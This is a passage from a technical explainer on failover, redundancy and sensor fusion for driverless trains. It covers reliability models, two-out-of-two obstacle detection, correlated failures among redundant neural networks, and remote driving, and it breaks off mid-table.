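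In the model, every complex component, such as a driving channel or monitoring system, fails on average once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour). Every simple component, such as a voter, fails on average once in a million hours, and always silently. Components do not age, so these rates stay constant, and failed components are not repaired. In the baseline, 30% of failures in complex components are erratic, and the stored manoeuvre succeeds 85% of the time. Common-cause failures account for 12.5% of the failure rate of complex components. They do not affect simple components, which are assumed to be isolated well enough to fail only one at a time.

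Triple redundancy can fail in one additional way, when three working channels with different software choose three different but equally safe paths and leave the voters without a majority. The model includes three possible rates for this failure, once in 10,000, 100,000 or a million hours.

The values are preliminary estimates that the team agreed on with the working group, and nobody has compared the results with real vehicles. The rankings are therefore more informative than the probabilities they are based on.

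### Which design came out best

The answer depends on the measure. In this table, 1 is the best rank:

| Design | Avoiding the unsafe state, up to 35,000 hours | Staying in operation | Ending in a safe stop eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doer/Checker/Fallback by layer | 1 | 3 | 4–6 |
| Doer/Checker/Fallback by channel | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Triple redundancy, rare disagreement | 3 | 1–2 | 4–6 |
| AD-EYE | 4 | 4 | 1 |
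| Triple redundancy, medium disagreement | 5 | 1–2 | 4–6 |
| Triple redundancy, frequent disagreement | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The layered design is safest over 35,000 hours but among the worst in the last column. Without repairs, every car eventually fails, so the last column shows only how it fails. A design that keeps driving after its first failure usually lasts longer, but it has less protection against a second. The channel-wise design stops at the first failure, so it spends little time with reduced protection. Triple redundancy with rare disagreement is safer than the channel-wise design early in the period, but less safe later.

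Drago and colleagues then varied the assumptions one at a time. How often the channels disagree matters most for the ranking, because it moves triple redundancy from the top of the second column to the bottom. The other parameters had these effects:

- **Common-cause share.** Changing it altered how soon the designs failed but left their order the same.
- **Erratic share.** Raising it from 10% to 50% made an unsafe end more likely for the layered design and, less strongly, for triple redundancy. The channel-wise design and AD-EYE hardly changed.
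- **Success of the stored manoeuvre.** Raising it from 75% to 95% helped the channel-wise design and AD-EYE most, because they use the manoeuvre most often.

AD-EYE's average time to failure rises as more failures become erratic, but this is not an improvement. It rises partly because nothing checks the fallback, so an erratic fallback can remain unnoticed while the car keeps driving, and the model counts those hours as successful operation.

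### Applying the comparison to a train

A train can stop much more reliably than a car on a motorway because it doesn't have to steer to the roadside and the signalling system keeps other trains away from the track it occupies.

In the channel-wise design, the stored manoeuvre starts when the monitoring system goes silent. With the baseline values, this happens 7 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour and the manoeuvre fails in 15% of cases, giving about 10⁻⁶ unsafe outcomes per hour. If a train used its emergency brakes instead, and they failed only once in 10,000 applications, the rate from this cause would fall to 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Designs that stop at the first failure would gain the most, so the channel-wise design might well become safer than the layered one on a railway.

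Better brakes do not help when the monitoring system accepts a dangerous command. Common-cause failures occur about 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour in the baseline. If every such failure affected both the primary and the monitoring system, and each system then had a separate 30% chance of becoming erratic, both would be erratic 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour. This is an upper limit on the dangerous cases, since only some would be dangerous, but it is slightly above the SIL 3 rate of 10⁻⁷. On a train, independence between the primary and the monitoring system therefore probably matters more than the choice among the four designs.

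The assumption of no repair is also a poor fit for railways. A train that runs 5,000 hours a year takes seven years to reach 35,000 hours. After 10,000 hours without a test, the chance that the monitoring system has become erratic is about 3%. If the depot tested it thoroughly after every 24 hours of running, the chance would never exceed about 0.007%. Regular tests would mostly remove the disadvantage of designs that let failures accumulate, if the tests can detect erratic failures.

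A more serious limitation is that all complex components have the same failure rate. This made the comparison fair, since no reliable data exist for separate rates, but it leaves out the usual reason for adding a checker, which is that it can be more dependable than the learned component it checks. The model also treats a failure as a lasting change in a component. A neural network that overlooks one person but detects the next has not failed under this definition, so no backup takes over.

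Stopping at the first failure also has a drawback, because it could leave a train standing on an open line. If each train has three complex systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 trains would have up to 150 such stops a year.

### When a stop is dangerous

A stopped train is usually safe from collision, but its passengers may face other dangers. In a tunnel, they may be trapped in smoke. On a bridge without a walkway, it is hard for them to leave the train and for rescuers to reach it. If the wait is long, some may climb out onto the neighbouring track. The train also blocks the line for trains behind it and, if it has stopped across a level crossing, the road for ambulances.

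Hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor, so an unnecessary emergency stop in a crowded train may injure people. With the braking values assumed earlier, a train at 60 km/h needs 188 m to stop with the emergency brakes and 265 m with the gentler service brakes. If perception fails while 300 m of track is confirmed clear, the train has enough room to stop with the service brakes.

If a train loses perception in a burning tunnel, it may be better to keep going than to stop. A train 3 km from the exit at 80 km/h gets out in 135 seconds. If it meets a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours, the chance of meeting one on the way out is about 1 in 270,000, which is very likely a smaller risk than stopping in the smoke.

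In such a case, the backup also needs to work only briefly. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a backup that is working at the start has about a 4 in 10 million chance of failing within 135 seconds. So a railway can make a train fail-operational for a few minutes much more easily than for a whole day. But the controller needs a map of places where the train should not stop, a reliable fire alarm and a rule for deciding when one danger outweighs the other.

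### Degraded modes for a driverless train

Peleska and colleagues included failover in their design for a GoA 4 train on an open line. The kernel, the conventional part of ATP that controls the brakes, chooses among four modes:

| Mode | Who drives | When the kernel selects it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous normal | ATO | All necessary functions work |
| Autonomous degraded | ATO, for example at lower speed | The train's position is uncertain, or there is an obstacle |
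| Remote control | A person in a control centre | The train has lost a vital autonomous function |
| Manual | A driver who boards the train | Remote control is unavailable |

A train whose position has become uncertain, for example, slows down until it passes a balise. It can then return to normal operation. After an emergency stop, ATO and the signalling system determine together where and when normal running may resume, while ATP continues to limit every movement.

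If one of two sensors fails, the train may continue for a limited time, but it must leave autonomous operation if the sensor does not recover. If both sensors work but their channels disagree, the kernel uses the more cautious result where there is one. For example, it treats a signal as "stop" if one channel reads "stop" and the other reads "proceed". If both sensors fail, the train makes an emergency stop and waits for a person to take over. Peleska and colleagues give permanent disagreement between the obstacle detectors as another reason to switch to remote or manual control.

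These transitions depend on what perception reports, so two channels that both miss a person will leave the train in normal mode.

The rule for a total sensor failure also conflicts with the tunnel case. Smoke could block the view of every camera, and the rule would stop the train in the smoke. An exception for tunnels would need its own safety argument, since it would allow the train to move without a view of the track.

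### Remote driving

A remote driver could move a stranded train without waiting for somebody to reach it by road. At 20 km/h, a train 4 km from the next station would get there in 12 minutes. According to *Remote control desk in Industry 4.0 for train driver* (2024), the French project TELLi studied using remote driving to recover a GoA 4 train, with or without passengers, after an ATO failure has stopped it on the line.

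*D12.1* (Funke, Haber and colleagues, 2026), a report for Europe's Rail, sets out how European railways could introduce remote driving. If a passenger train fails during an automated depot run, the remote driver must at least bring it back to the nearest station or depot, where local staff take over. This may require the remote driver to change the active cab so that the train can reverse. Locomotive-hauled trains may also need remote coupling. A freight train at GoA 4 has no staff on board, so Funke and colleagues consider remote driving an important way to clear the line, perhaps at limited speed as far as the next depot. They conclude that remote driving and GoA 4 operation have to be ready at the same time.

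Trials have shown that the basic technology for remote driving works. Europe's Rail reports successful trials in Norway, the Netherlands and Switzerland. In the Dutch trial, the operator NS and the manufacturer CAF moved empty passenger trains remotely, including on main lines. The remote driver either drove the train directly or supervised ATO. Funke and colleagues call the results for cameras and transmission delay promising.

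The Dutch train still carried a local driver as well as the remote one, which made the operation more expensive than ordinary driving. The control centre had no safety radio connection to the signaller, and the remote driver used the Dutch national train protection system instead of the ETCS display that a common European solution would need. Funke and colleagues insist that a railway must not remove the driver from the train until emergency calls always reach a responsible remote operator, who must answer them.

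CAF also describes a demonstration at the De Vork depot and Groningen station, where a remotely driven run came before a fully autonomous one. The sequence was planned, so it gives little evidence about using remote driving to rescue a train whose automation has just failed.

A lost radio link is itself a silent failure, and it leaves the remote driver unable to command a stop. Funke and colleagues therefore want the train to apply its emergency brakes automatically when it detects the loss. This is fail-safe, but radio reception can be poor in tunnels and cuttings, where stopping may be least desirable. A railway that relies on remote driving to get trains out of tunnels needs dependable radio coverage there.

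The backup may also share the original fault. A remote driver sees the track through cameras, and if fog or dirt has obscured the cameras that the neural network uses, the driver may not have a better view. Remote driving is therefore a better backup for failed software than for failed sensors, unless the driver has separate cameras. A remote driver who has been watching several trains also needs time to understand the situation of one of them, so the train should normally be stationary before the driver takes control.

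### AutomatedTrain and AVVO

The most recent railway demonstration comes from AutomatedTrain, a German project that ran from July 2023 to September 2026. The infrastructure company DB InfraGO and eight partners received about €42 million in public funding. They automated train preparation, shutdown and the short trip between a siding and the first station.

The project equipped two trains. One, a Siemens Mireo, ran automatically at up to 40 km/h at the Wegberg-Wildenrath test centre, according to *AutomatedTrain* (2026), a handbook from Deutsche Bahn's digital rail programme, Digitale Schiene Deutschland. Siemens also scheduled demonstrations on a line in Berlin-Spandau during the InnoTrans trade fair in September 2026. The other train, from the Stuttgart S-Bahn, tested Bosch's obstacle detection on the city's network in shadow mode, so the detector ran but could not control the train.

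A controller called AVVO (Advanced Vital Vehicle Operation) coordinates the Mireo. According to Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, it connects the automated systems, controls direction and braking, monitors the train's movement and communicates with the control centre. If anything malfunctions, AVVO is meant to bring the train to a safe state.

Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025) explains the reaction to an obstacle, using the project's general name for such a controller, the automatic processing module:

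1. The obstacle detector reports an object on or near the track.
2. The module calculates the braking distance and sounds the horn.
3. Depending on the zone in which the object lies, it commands service braking through ATO or applies the emergency brakes directly through the vehicle's control system.
4. It reports the position, the type of object and the reaction to the control centre.
5. A person in the control centre decides what happens next.

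The train does not restart by itself after such a stop, because the project considers human assessment quicker and more reliable than present technology. The emergency command bypasses ETCS, whereas Peleska and colleagues route it through ATP. The direct route shortens the reaction time and, according to the project, makes approval easier. But the safety argument for obstacles must then depend on the module and detector, without ATP.

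As of December 2025, the project planned no safety-relevant functions based on machine learning, because current standards do not support them. The train therefore reacts the same way to every object on the track, without trying to classify it. Comparison with a digital map helps prevent false alarms from fixed equipment. This approach is practical at 40 km/h, but it provides no evidence that a learned detector can protect a train at 120 km/h.

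In Siemens' announcement, the head of its rail infrastructure business says the project proves fully automated driving feasible on open railways, but the test conditions were much more limited. The Mireo ran in a protected environment with a safety driver on board, the project's scenario left out passengers and level crossings, and ETCS kept other trains away. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, including the switch between GoA 4 and GoA 2. Because a safety driver was available, it did not show that a train can recover from a failure with nobody on board.

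The independent assessor TÜV Süd examined the project's work on architecture and requirements, which is useful preparation but does not approve the train for service. Siemens says the project laid the groundwork for standards and later approval, and the Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that it will not immediately bring driverless trains into commercial service. Two parts that failover depends on are also at an early stage. The project has tried its system for diagnosing sensor faults only as a laboratory prototype, and it has specified a safe onboard computer that still has to be developed.

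## Two-out-of-two detection

In a two-out-of-two (2oo2) detector, two channels examine the track continuously, and a voter passes on "clear track" only if both report it. If either channel reports an obstacle, the train brakes. This can help when a neural network in one channel overlooks a person, as long as the other channel detects them. Failover does not help in this case because no component reports a fault.

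### Two computers that must agree

Railway signalling has long used pairs of computers. Both run the same calculation, and a simple comparator passes on a command, such as a green signal, only if the results match. If a memory fault changes one computer's result, the comparison fails and the signal stays red. Neither computer has to be perfectly reliable, because two random hardware faults are unlikely to produce the same wrong result at the same moment.

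Two-out-of-two detection protects only against faults that affect the computers separately. If a programmer has entered the wrong speed limit, both computers use it and agree. Railways therefore control software errors through strict development methods. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that EN 50129, the standard for electronic signalling systems, accepts redundancy as a fail-safe measure only against random hardware faults.

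Two-out-of-two voting cannot detect an error that both channels share, such as a wrong speed limit or a flaw in a trained network. Suppose two computers run copies of one network on images from the same camera. A memory fault in one copy will probably make their outputs disagree. But if the network fails to detect a person in a dark coat, both copies report clear track and the voter accepts the result. If the network misses 1% of obstacles, the pair also misses 1%. Reducing that figure requires channels that differ enough to miss different obstacles.

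### Which result needs agreement

Engineers use "two out of two" in opposite senses. For Gleirscher and colleagues, "N out of M" means that N of the M channels must give consistent results before the voter accepts them; otherwise, the system goes to a safe state. In chemical plants and other process industries, engineers usually count the channels needed to trigger a shutdown. They would call the railway detector "one out of two", because one channel can trigger the brakes.

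An engineer who read "two out of two" in the process-industry sense would build a detector that brakes only if both channels detect the obstacle. If each channel independently missed 1% of obstacles, the pair would miss about 2%. A specification should therefore state that both channels must agree the track is clear before the system treats it as clear.

The voter in the design by Gleirscher and colleagues follows simple rules:

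- If either channel reports an obstacle, the voter reports an obstacle.
- If both report an obstacle at different distances, it passes on the shorter distance.
- If the channels contradict each other, it also raises an error flag, and a lasting disagreement counts as a perception fault.

None of these rules involves interpreting an image, so engineers can specify and verify the voter conventionally.

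### How much a second channel helps

If two channels each miss 1% of obstacles and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle in 0.01% of cases. That is a hundredfold improvement, but independence is a strong condition. Let p be the miss probability of each channel and c the share of its misses that have a cause in common with the other channel, such as fog or a gap in shared training data. Then

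probability that both miss = c·p + ((1 − c)·p)²

If each channel has a 1% miss rate and a tenth of those misses share a cause, the combined miss rate is about 0.11%, with 0.1% from shared causes and 0.0081% from independent misses that coincide. The second channel then reduces misses by a factor of nine, instead of the factor of 100 expected if all misses were independent.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both miss, if each channel misses 1% | Both miss, if each channel misses 0.5% |
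|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010% | 0.0025% |
| 1% | 0.020% | 0.0075% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.052% |
| 50% | 0.503% | 0.251% |
| All (identical copies) | 1% | 0.5% |

Better training also reduces joint misses less when the channels' misses share a cause. Halving each channel's miss rate cuts the joint miss rate to a quarter if the channels are independent, but only to about half if a tenth of the misses are shared.

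The second channel also adds false alarms, because either channel can stop the train. If each wrongly reports an obstacle on 0.1% of journeys, together they do so on almost 0.2%. The total is somewhat lower if both channels react to the same shadows.

### A camera-only detector for freight trains

Gleirscher and colleagues calculated whether a detector built on this principle could reach their target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour on a GoA 4 freight train. In their basic module, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. Each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring, and the two are not linked. The assessment has five steps.

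#### The fault tree

A fault tree traces a hazard back to the events that could cause it. Here the hazard is a report of "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present. This can happen either when the channels disagree and the voter mishandles the contradiction, or when both channels fail together through their sensors or perception software.

Gleirscher and colleagues require SIL 4 development for the hardware and ordinary software, so they exclude design errors in both. The remaining failures are random hardware faults and the perception software's systematic failure to recognise certain obstacles.

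#### Testing for overlooked obstacle types

Testers could estimate a channel's miss probability by showing it many obstacles and counting the misses, but very small probabilities require enormous samples. Gleirscher and colleagues cite an estimate of 10¹³ images for a misclassification probability of 10⁻¹².

They propose a test based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets somebody must buy to collect every type of coupon. The coupons here are classes of obstacle image. Two images belong to the same class if one can be changed gradually into the other without the network's result ever changing on the way. Testers draw random obstacle images until every known class has appeared. If class i turns up with probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

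E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx

For 100 equally common classes, this gives about 519 images. Rare classes raise the number sharply.

The testers then suppose there is one more class, containing obstacles that the network reports as clear track. They calculate how many more images they would need to find an example at the chosen confidence level. If none turns up in that many images, they can reject the supposition. For an overlooked type that makes up one obstacle in 1,000, this again takes about 3,000 independent images at 95% confidence.

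This still requires large samples, because excluding a type ten times rarer takes ten times as many images. But it lets testers check whether their images have covered every class that the network distinguishes, which they cannot tell from a count of misses alone. The classes are simpler to define for the conventional channel, where images belong together if they take the same path through the program.

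#### Testing whether the channels are independent

Gleirscher and colleagues then test whether the two channels evaluate images similarly. Testers run both channels on the same images, use an existing method to identify the pixels essential to each result, and apply a chi-squared test, a standard check for statistical dependence. If the test finds a dependence, developers retrain the network on different data or change its structure.

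They conclude from independent pixel patterns that the misses are independent too, but this does not follow. If one channel recognised people by their heads and the other by their legs, the essential pixels would differ, yet both channels could miss a person in dark clothes in front of a dark embankment. Failing to find a dependence is also weaker evidence than showing that there is none, especially with a small sample.

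#### The Markov model

A Markov model describes a system as a set of states, with a rate for each transition between them. In this model, the states follow a single image through sensing, perception, communication and voting, and each stage can fail. A program called a model checker calculates how often an obstacle, or an image too degraded to use, passes through without a warning.

Perception errors dominated the result. Faults in the sensors and voter hardly mattered, so the module's miss probability was practically the product of the two channels' miss probabilities. Published results suggested that neither kind of channel could yet get below 2%, and the worked example assumes 4% for each:

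0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

Gleirscher and colleagues assume two demands in 24 hours, counting degraded images as well as obstacles. One module would then fail dangerously about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, over 1,000 times the target. They printed this rate as 6 × 10⁻⁵. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues corrected it later in 2023 in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

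#### Three modules under a further voter

The last step combines three modules in a three-out-of-three (3oo3) arrangement. The train may continue only if all three report clear track, so any disagreement brings it to a stop. If the modules are independent, the hazard rate is

(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times lower than the target. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a detector, using only cameras, can already be certified for freight trains running at up to 120 km/h.

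### What the result depends on

The calculation is only as good as its assumptions, and several of them are demanding:

- **Independence.** All six channels must miss obstacles independently. This requires three conventional programs and three networks that differ substantially from one another.
- **Equal quality.** Conventional image processing must do as well as the neural network, with 4% misses each.
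- **Visible bad weather.** At least one channel must notice when fog, snow or a sandstorm has ruined its images, and the train then makes an emergency stop. Images without discernible shapes would reveal dense fog, but thin fog may hide a distant person while the track nearby remains visible.
- **Error-free conventional parts.** The voters and other software must contain no design errors. A common fault in the final voter would defeat all six channels.
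- **One image per obstacle.** The model treats an encounter as a single request. A real detector examines many images as the train approaches, and the misses in successive images are related.
- **Speed and cargo.** The limit of 120 km/h again reflects the lack of evidence for higher speeds. The later report by Peleska and colleagues adds that trains with dangerous goods may need a driver, because a collision could do much more harm.

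Independence between the channels matters most by far. If just one in 1,000 of a channel's misses has a cause that makes all six channels miss, the detector misses 0.004% of obstacles for this reason alone. With two demands a day, its hazard rate is then 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 33 times the target. To meet the target, no more than about one miss in 33,000 could be common to all six channels, a proportion too small to verify with any practical test.

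The requirement is much easier to meet if demands are rarer. With one dangerous obstacle every 10,000 hours, one miss in 40 could be common to all six channels and the design would still meet the requirement. A single module with independent channels would reach 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is close to the target without the other two modules. The amount of redundancy needed therefore depends on the assumed demand rate, and a railway should measure that rate before buying six channels.

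The hazard calculation also leaves out false alarms. Suppose each channel raises one false alarm every 1,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would make about 5,000 unnecessary stops a year with one channel and 30,000 with six.

Peleska and colleagues consider a two-out-of-three arrangement to reduce these stops. The train could proceed if two modules reported clear track, so a false alarm in one module would not stop it. However, the miss rate would be higher, because any two modules that fail together can outvote the third. With a 4% miss rate per channel, the hazard rate would be about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, six times the target. To meet the target, each channel's miss rate would have to fall to about 2.5%, close to the best published figure the group cites.

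The later report also develops the method for identifying image classes, but tests it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. No public database of railway obstacles existed at the time. Recordings of people on the track in Görlitz have since become available, but testing the method on railway obstacles requires many types of obstacle in many conditions. The calculation remains a design study with plausible inputs, since nobody has measured six such channels on a train.

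### Evidence against independence

In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers tried to extend redundancy to design errors. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same task, and a voter compares the results. The engineers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 27 programmers at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor, without communicating with each other. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Les Hatton later found the same with a different task.

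The explanation lies in the inputs. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarises theoretical work from the 1980s, which showed that some inputs are hard for everyone, so failures coincide however separately the programmers work. The same applies to obstacles. Suppose that 90% of obstacles are easy and each channel misses 0.2% of them, while 10% are hard, such as people in dark clothes at dusk, and each channel misses 8.2%. Each channel then misses 1% overall. Even if the channels err independently within each group, they both miss

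0.9 × 0.002² + 0.1 × 0.082² = 0.068%

of all obstacles, nearly seven times the 0.01% that the overall figures suggest. No shared code or training data is necessary for this effect.

Shared parts make the two channels more likely to fail together. The same 2026 paper describes a satellite catalogue with two checks that both imported the same table of status codes. An error in the table affected both checks in the same way, so comparing their results could not reveal it. On a train, both channels could rely on the same program to locate the rails. If it places the track three metres too far to the left, both may detect a person on the track but classify them as standing safely to one side, even if the channels use separate cameras and networks.

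Neural networks can also fail together. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) describes image classifiers whose failures remained correlated even though researchers had trained them explicitly to fail independently. In one comparison among results of similar uncertainty, the correlation coefficient fell to 0.07, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that both classifiers always fail together. The paper still considers this too high to assume independence.

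The reason becomes clear when failures are rare. For two channels with the same miss probability p and correlation ρ,

probability that both miss = p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

With p = 1% and ρ = 0.07, the result is 0.079%, eight times the value for independent channels. In the 2021 experiments, the correlation was also strongest where the networks were most certain of their answers. A monitor that flags low confidence would therefore tend to miss the errors that the channels share.

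Language models also make correlated errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about models that write and test software, cites a finding that this correlation grows stronger as models become more capable. It also warns that models from different suppliers may share training data or derive from a common model. It is uncertain whether the trend holds for obstacle detectors, but buying two networks from two companies does not prove that their errors are independent.

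*Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024), however, reports nearly independent errors among classifiers that used separate training data and separate features of each example. Their error correlation was of the order of 0.01 on a scale where fully correlated classifiers with 60% accuracy would score 0.24, which gives a coefficient of roughly 0.04. If two channels each had a 1% miss rate, that correlation would still produce a joint miss rate of 0.05%, five times the rate for independent channels. Near independence is good enough for many uses, but it does not justify multiplying six small probabilities together.

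A second channel is still useful. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* notes Hatton's finding that several versions can improve reliability without being independent. In the example where the channels share a tenth of their misses, the pair misses 0.11%, while one channel would miss 1%. Claiming 0.01% would be wrong because that figure assumes the channels' misses are independent.

### Making the channels differ

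Gleirscher and colleagues answer the objection partly by using different technologies for the two channels. They prefer a second channel without machine learning, though they also allow two differently trained networks. A conventional program is not trained on data, so gaps in the network's training data do not affect it. Both channels can still struggle with the same inputs, because a person who barely stands out from the background is difficult for any camera-based method to detect.

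The conventional channel may also be much less accurate than the learned one. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* compares both approaches on a different railway task, recognising that a train has run over something. A neural network reached 99.6% accuracy, against 85% and 88.6% for two methods with fixed thresholds. If all the errors were misses, the network and the better threshold method would both miss 0.046% of events, assuming independence. Two networks with a tenth of their misses in common would both miss 0.041%, so the mixed pair would do slightly worse despite its independence. A conventional channel with so many errors might also cause frequent false alarms.

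CLEARSY (2026) proposes a different use for conventional software. The network must produce a "track free" result in a form that a safety controller can verify against the camera image. This is closer to a Doer-Checker pair than to two channels. The controller also depends on the same image as the network.

Using different types of sensors addresses causes of detection failure that using different software cannot. Ordinary cameras don't work in the dark, but lidar does because it supplies its own light, and radar works in fog that stops both from working. Gleirscher and colleagues expect radar and lidar to reduce the hazard rate further, partly because the system can merge their results with those of the cameras instead of voting on them.

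Strict voting has a drawback when the sensors have different ranges. Both channels must confirm that the track is clear, so the shorter range limits the train's speed. If a camera can confirm 500 m but the lidar only 200 m, the train may travel at 62 km/h rather than 102 km/h. To use 2oo2 voting at 120 km/h, a railway needs two different sensors with enough range, and lidar's range is already a disadvantage at that speed.

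### Measuring how often both channels miss

The most direct way to test whether two channels fail independently is to count the obstacles that both miss. Suppose testers collect 100 obstacles that one channel missed and show them to the other under the same conditions. If each channel misses 1% of obstacles and the misses are independent, the second should miss about one of the 100. If a tenth of the misses have a cause that affects both channels, it should miss about 11. The difference is large enough to detect, but collecting 100 misses takes around 10,000 encounters.

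The test obstacles also need to include hard cases in realistic proportions. In the example with easy and hard obstacles, if only the easy ones were tested, the channels would appear independent, each with a miss rate of 0.2%, and the predicted joint miss rate would be more than 100 times too low.

In normal service, when only one channel reports a real obstacle, the disagreement reveals the other channel's miss. When both channels miss an obstacle, the voter records clear track, so an operator can find these cases only with an independent reference, such as a driver on board during trials, a lineside camera or a record of collisions.

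The safety case should then use the measured joint miss rate, or its upper confidence limit, instead of the product of the two separate rates. As with a runtime monitor, that figure applies only to the versions tested. Retraining both networks on the same new images could improve each one but also make them more alike.

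## Fused detector outputs

In a 2oo2 detector, a report of an obstacle from either channel stops the train. A fusion algorithm instead merges the reports into one estimate, so strong evidence of clear track from one sensor can outweigh weak evidence of an obstacle from another. This can prevent unnecessary stops, but the algorithm can also discard a correct report.

### Levels of fusion

A train can combine its sensors at three levels:

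- **Raw data.** The system merges the measurements before any detector interprets them, for example by adding a lidar distance to each camera pixel. This keeps the most information, but the sensors must be precisely aligned. An error of half a degree shifts a lidar point 300 m away by 2.6 m, which could move a person from the track to a spot beside it.
- **Features.** A separate neural network turns each sensor's data into features, which are numbers describing shapes, edges and the like. A further network combines them, so the fusion is itself a learned component.
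- **Decisions.** Each detector produces its own result, and the fusion algorithm merges the results. Engineers can test each detector separately and write the combining rule as ordinary software.

Decision-level fusion is the easiest to verify, but it loses weak evidence. If the camera and the lidar each pick up a trace of a person that is too faint to report, the fusion algorithm receives two "clear track" results.

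### Combining rules

The simplest rule for merging decisions is a majority vote. *Robust Semantic Segmentation by Redundant Networks with a Layer-Specific Loss Contribution* uses this rule to combine the outputs of three networks that label road scenes. One of the three keeps adapting while the vehicle drives, which makes it harder to attack but would also make an accident harder to reconstruct.

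Averaging the detectors' probabilities uses more information than a vote. If three detectors output obstacle probabilities of 90%, 20% and 10%, the average is 40%. A variant gives more weight to detectors that report higher confidence. This works only if confidence matches accuracy; otherwise, an overconfident detector dominates the result.

Bayesian updating starts with the probability of an obstacle before any detector reports, then adjusts it for each report according to how informative the report is.

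### When the camera and the lidar disagree

Bayesian updating is easiest to calculate with odds, which here are the probability of an obstacle divided by the probability of no obstacle. Suppose the prior odds are 0.001, so about one in 1,000 stretches of track the train examines contains an obstacle. The camera reports an obstacle and the lidar reports clear track.

Each report multiplies the odds by a factor. The factor is how often the detector gives that report when there is an obstacle, divided by how often it gives the same report when the track is clear:

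- The camera reports an obstacle for 90% of obstacles and for 1.8% of clear stretches, so its factor is 0.9 / 0.018 = 50.
- The lidar reports clear track for 19% of obstacles and for 95% of clear stretches, so its factor is 0.19 / 0.95 = 0.2.

The new odds are

0.001 × 50 × 0.2 = 0.01

which is a probability of about 1%. A 2oo2 detector brakes here because the camera has reported an obstacle. A fused detector brakes only if its threshold is below 1%.

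### Choosing the threshold

With the same two sensors, the probability of an obstacle is about 45% if both report one, 1% if only the camera does and 0.16% if only the lidar does. The threshold determines which of these cases stop the train. If the sensors err independently, the results are:

| Train brakes above | Reports that stop the train | Obstacles missed | False alarms on clear stretches |
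|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both sensors | 27% | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | Camera, with or without lidar | 10% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | Either sensor | 1.9% | 6.7% |

At the lowest threshold, the fused detector behaves exactly like a 2oo2 detector. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but adds misses.

Fusion can improve on 2oo2 when the detectors supply graded results instead of a yes or no. Suppose each sensor picks up a faint trace that multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 20. One trace alone gives a probability of 2%, but both give 29%. With a threshold of 10%, the train brakes for an obstacle that neither sensor would have reported by itself.

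A railway could derive the threshold from the consequences. Braking is better when the odds of an obstacle exceed the harm of an unnecessary stop divided by the harm of a collision. A threshold of 1% implies that a collision is only about 100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, which would be hard to defend if the obstacle might be a person.

### Why the fusion algorithm becomes safety-critical

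Unlike the voter in a 2oo2 detector, a fusion algorithm has a rule for suppressing reports of obstacles, so a wrong value in the algorithm can cause a miss even when a detector has correctly reported the obstacle.

A lidar with a range of 200 m reports clear track whether or not a person is standing 400 m ahead, so its report carries no information about that distance and its factor should be 1. The probability of an obstacle is then 4.8%. If the software still uses 0.2, it calculates 1%, and with a threshold of 2% the train carries on. The factors also change with the weather and the type of obstacle, so engineers have to measure them for each combination that matters.

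The prior odds matter just as much. If a train meets one obstacle in 10,000 hours and examines a new stretch every 10 seconds, the prior odds are about 1 in 3.6 million. Even if both sensors report an obstacle, the probability of an obstacle is only 0.02%, so a detector with a 1% threshold would not report it. The arithmetic is correct, but sensors with this many false alarms are too unreliable to establish that something so rare has happened. Lowering the threshold would make the train stop constantly.

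Multiplying the factors also assumes that the sensors err independently, and a common cause makes the result look more certain than it is.

A second sensor is of little use if the fusion system does not use its data. The trade publication Electronics360 cites a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which the camera system failed to recognise a light-coloured lorry in bright sun. The car also had radar, but its perception system was not fully set up to use it as a backup.

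### Three networks that find the track

Thomas and Conrad write that one way to compensate for the low integrity of a single network is to run dissimilar networks in parallel and merge their results. Thomas had already helped to build such a system at HTW Berlin. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (Jaß and Thomas, 2025) describes how three networks mark the train's own track in a camera image.

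All three networks receive the same image and estimate, for each pixel, the probability that it belongs to the track:

- WCID, designed to find road lanes, is small, with about 500,000 adjustable weights.
- VGG16-UNet passes fine spatial detail directly to its later layers, which should help with distant track.
- MobileNet–SegNet uses a design intended for devices with little computing power.

The team used 15,519 images. Of these, 8,500 came from RailSem19, a public collection of railway scenes, and 7,019 from videos of the Nordland line in Norway, filmed in all four seasons. The 2,328 test images all came from the Nordland line, which also supplied 3,897 of the training images. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the networks would perform on an unfamiliar line.

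#### Two ways to combine them

Maximum confidence voting uses the whole result of the network with the highest confidence score. Pixel majority voting classifies each pixel separately and marks it as track if at least two networks do.

Jaß and Thomas measured quality by overlap, the area that both the result and the correct answer mark as track, divided by the area that either marks. The two larger networks averaged about 0.95, and WCID did slightly worse. The combined results compare with the individual ones as follows:

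| Rule | Outcome | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum confidence | Chose the best network's result | 56.9% |
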